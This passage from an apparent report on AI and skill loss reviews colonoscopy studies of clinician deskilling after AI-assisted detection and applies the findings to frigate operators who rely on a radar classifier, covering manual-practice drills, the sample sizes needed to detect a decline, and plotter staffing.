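Researchers have measured skill loss more directly in medicine, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

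That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covers four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced.

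Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. This fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such a tool become less motivated and less focused without it.

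Other changes could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also considers differences between the two patient groups a major concern.

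The study's results with the AI on also support this caution. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced. If the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, a helpful tool should have raised the rate. The drop could be due to chance, but a change in patients or workload would also produce one.

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It found no lasting drop in the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

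| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall of six.

The two studies also addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the tool is gone. Even a temporary loss would matter on the frigate, where the classifier could fail in the middle of a watch. The Polish arrangement is closer to that case.

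Other evidence counts against a general loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later achieved better results. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), discusses a three-year Japanese study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline. The letter also raises the concern that the tool draws attention to trivial growths. In the Japanese data, examinations without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it.

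### From the clinic to the operations room

Finding a faint growth on a moving image is like finding a faint contact on a radar screen in that both require sustained attention and let a person wait for the software to mark something. Manual plotting is more like celestial navigation, a procedure that people forget through lack of use. The medical results therefore apply more to watching the display than to plotting.

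The loss could be worse at sea because the people and conditions also differ, but nobody has published a measurement. The Polish doctors had 28 years of experience on average, while a sailor may have started work after the classifier arrived. About a quarter of the patients had an adenoma, but only two in 1,000 of the frigate's tracks are threats, so operators get far less practice at recognising them. A doctor also has minutes to search, while a crew under missile attack has seconds.

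Military evidence is only beginning to appear. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, argues that reliance on AI can erode skills, especially cognitive ones. Seck (2026), in *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?*, reports on a year-long study that will use virtual reality to compare observation and recall with and without navigation aids. The guidance from CISA and its partners treats the loss of manual skill as a known risk but gives no rate for it. It recommends clear written procedures and training in checking an AI's output against other sensors, including human senses.

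A common proposal is to practise with the tool off. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish deferring to a wrong suggestion from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. They consider skill reallocation safe only if institutions preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend scheduled work without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues point to a similar loss of manual skill among airline pilots, but say their own study was designed to generate hypotheses.

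The Polish doctors already practised without AI in 47% of their examinations in the second period. If their skill really declined, unaided work alone did not prevent it. The frigate's operators should therefore also learn afterwards which contacts they got wrong. The instructor can tell them if the contacts are recorded or simulated, because the answers are then known.

A gradual decline is hard to measure on one ship. Suppose operators correctly identify 90% of contacts without the classifier, and this later falls to 84%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with an ordinary statistical test, the navy needs about 490 contacts from each period. At 40 contacts in a monthly drill, one ship would need about a year of drills to establish the starting level and another year to confirm the decline. Several ships could pool their results and get an answer in a few months if they use the same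 displays and test contacts.

Practice also depends on having the right people aboard. Demchak (2026), in *Cyberattack-Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Navies*, proposes that navies use "skill-needs rubrics" to distribute scarce specialists. Naval War College Review (2026) describes the result as a guide for naval commands on allocating staff to make AI systems resilient. The proposal is not evidence of how quickly skill fades, but navies could use the same method to assign people who can work without the AI.

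The frigate needs six qualified plotters, two on each of three watches. If it starts the year with eight and a third of them leave, it ends with five or six, and one watch may be short. The ship therefore needs to qualify about three new plotters a year, and the staffing plan should count plotters separately from the technicians who maintain the classifier.
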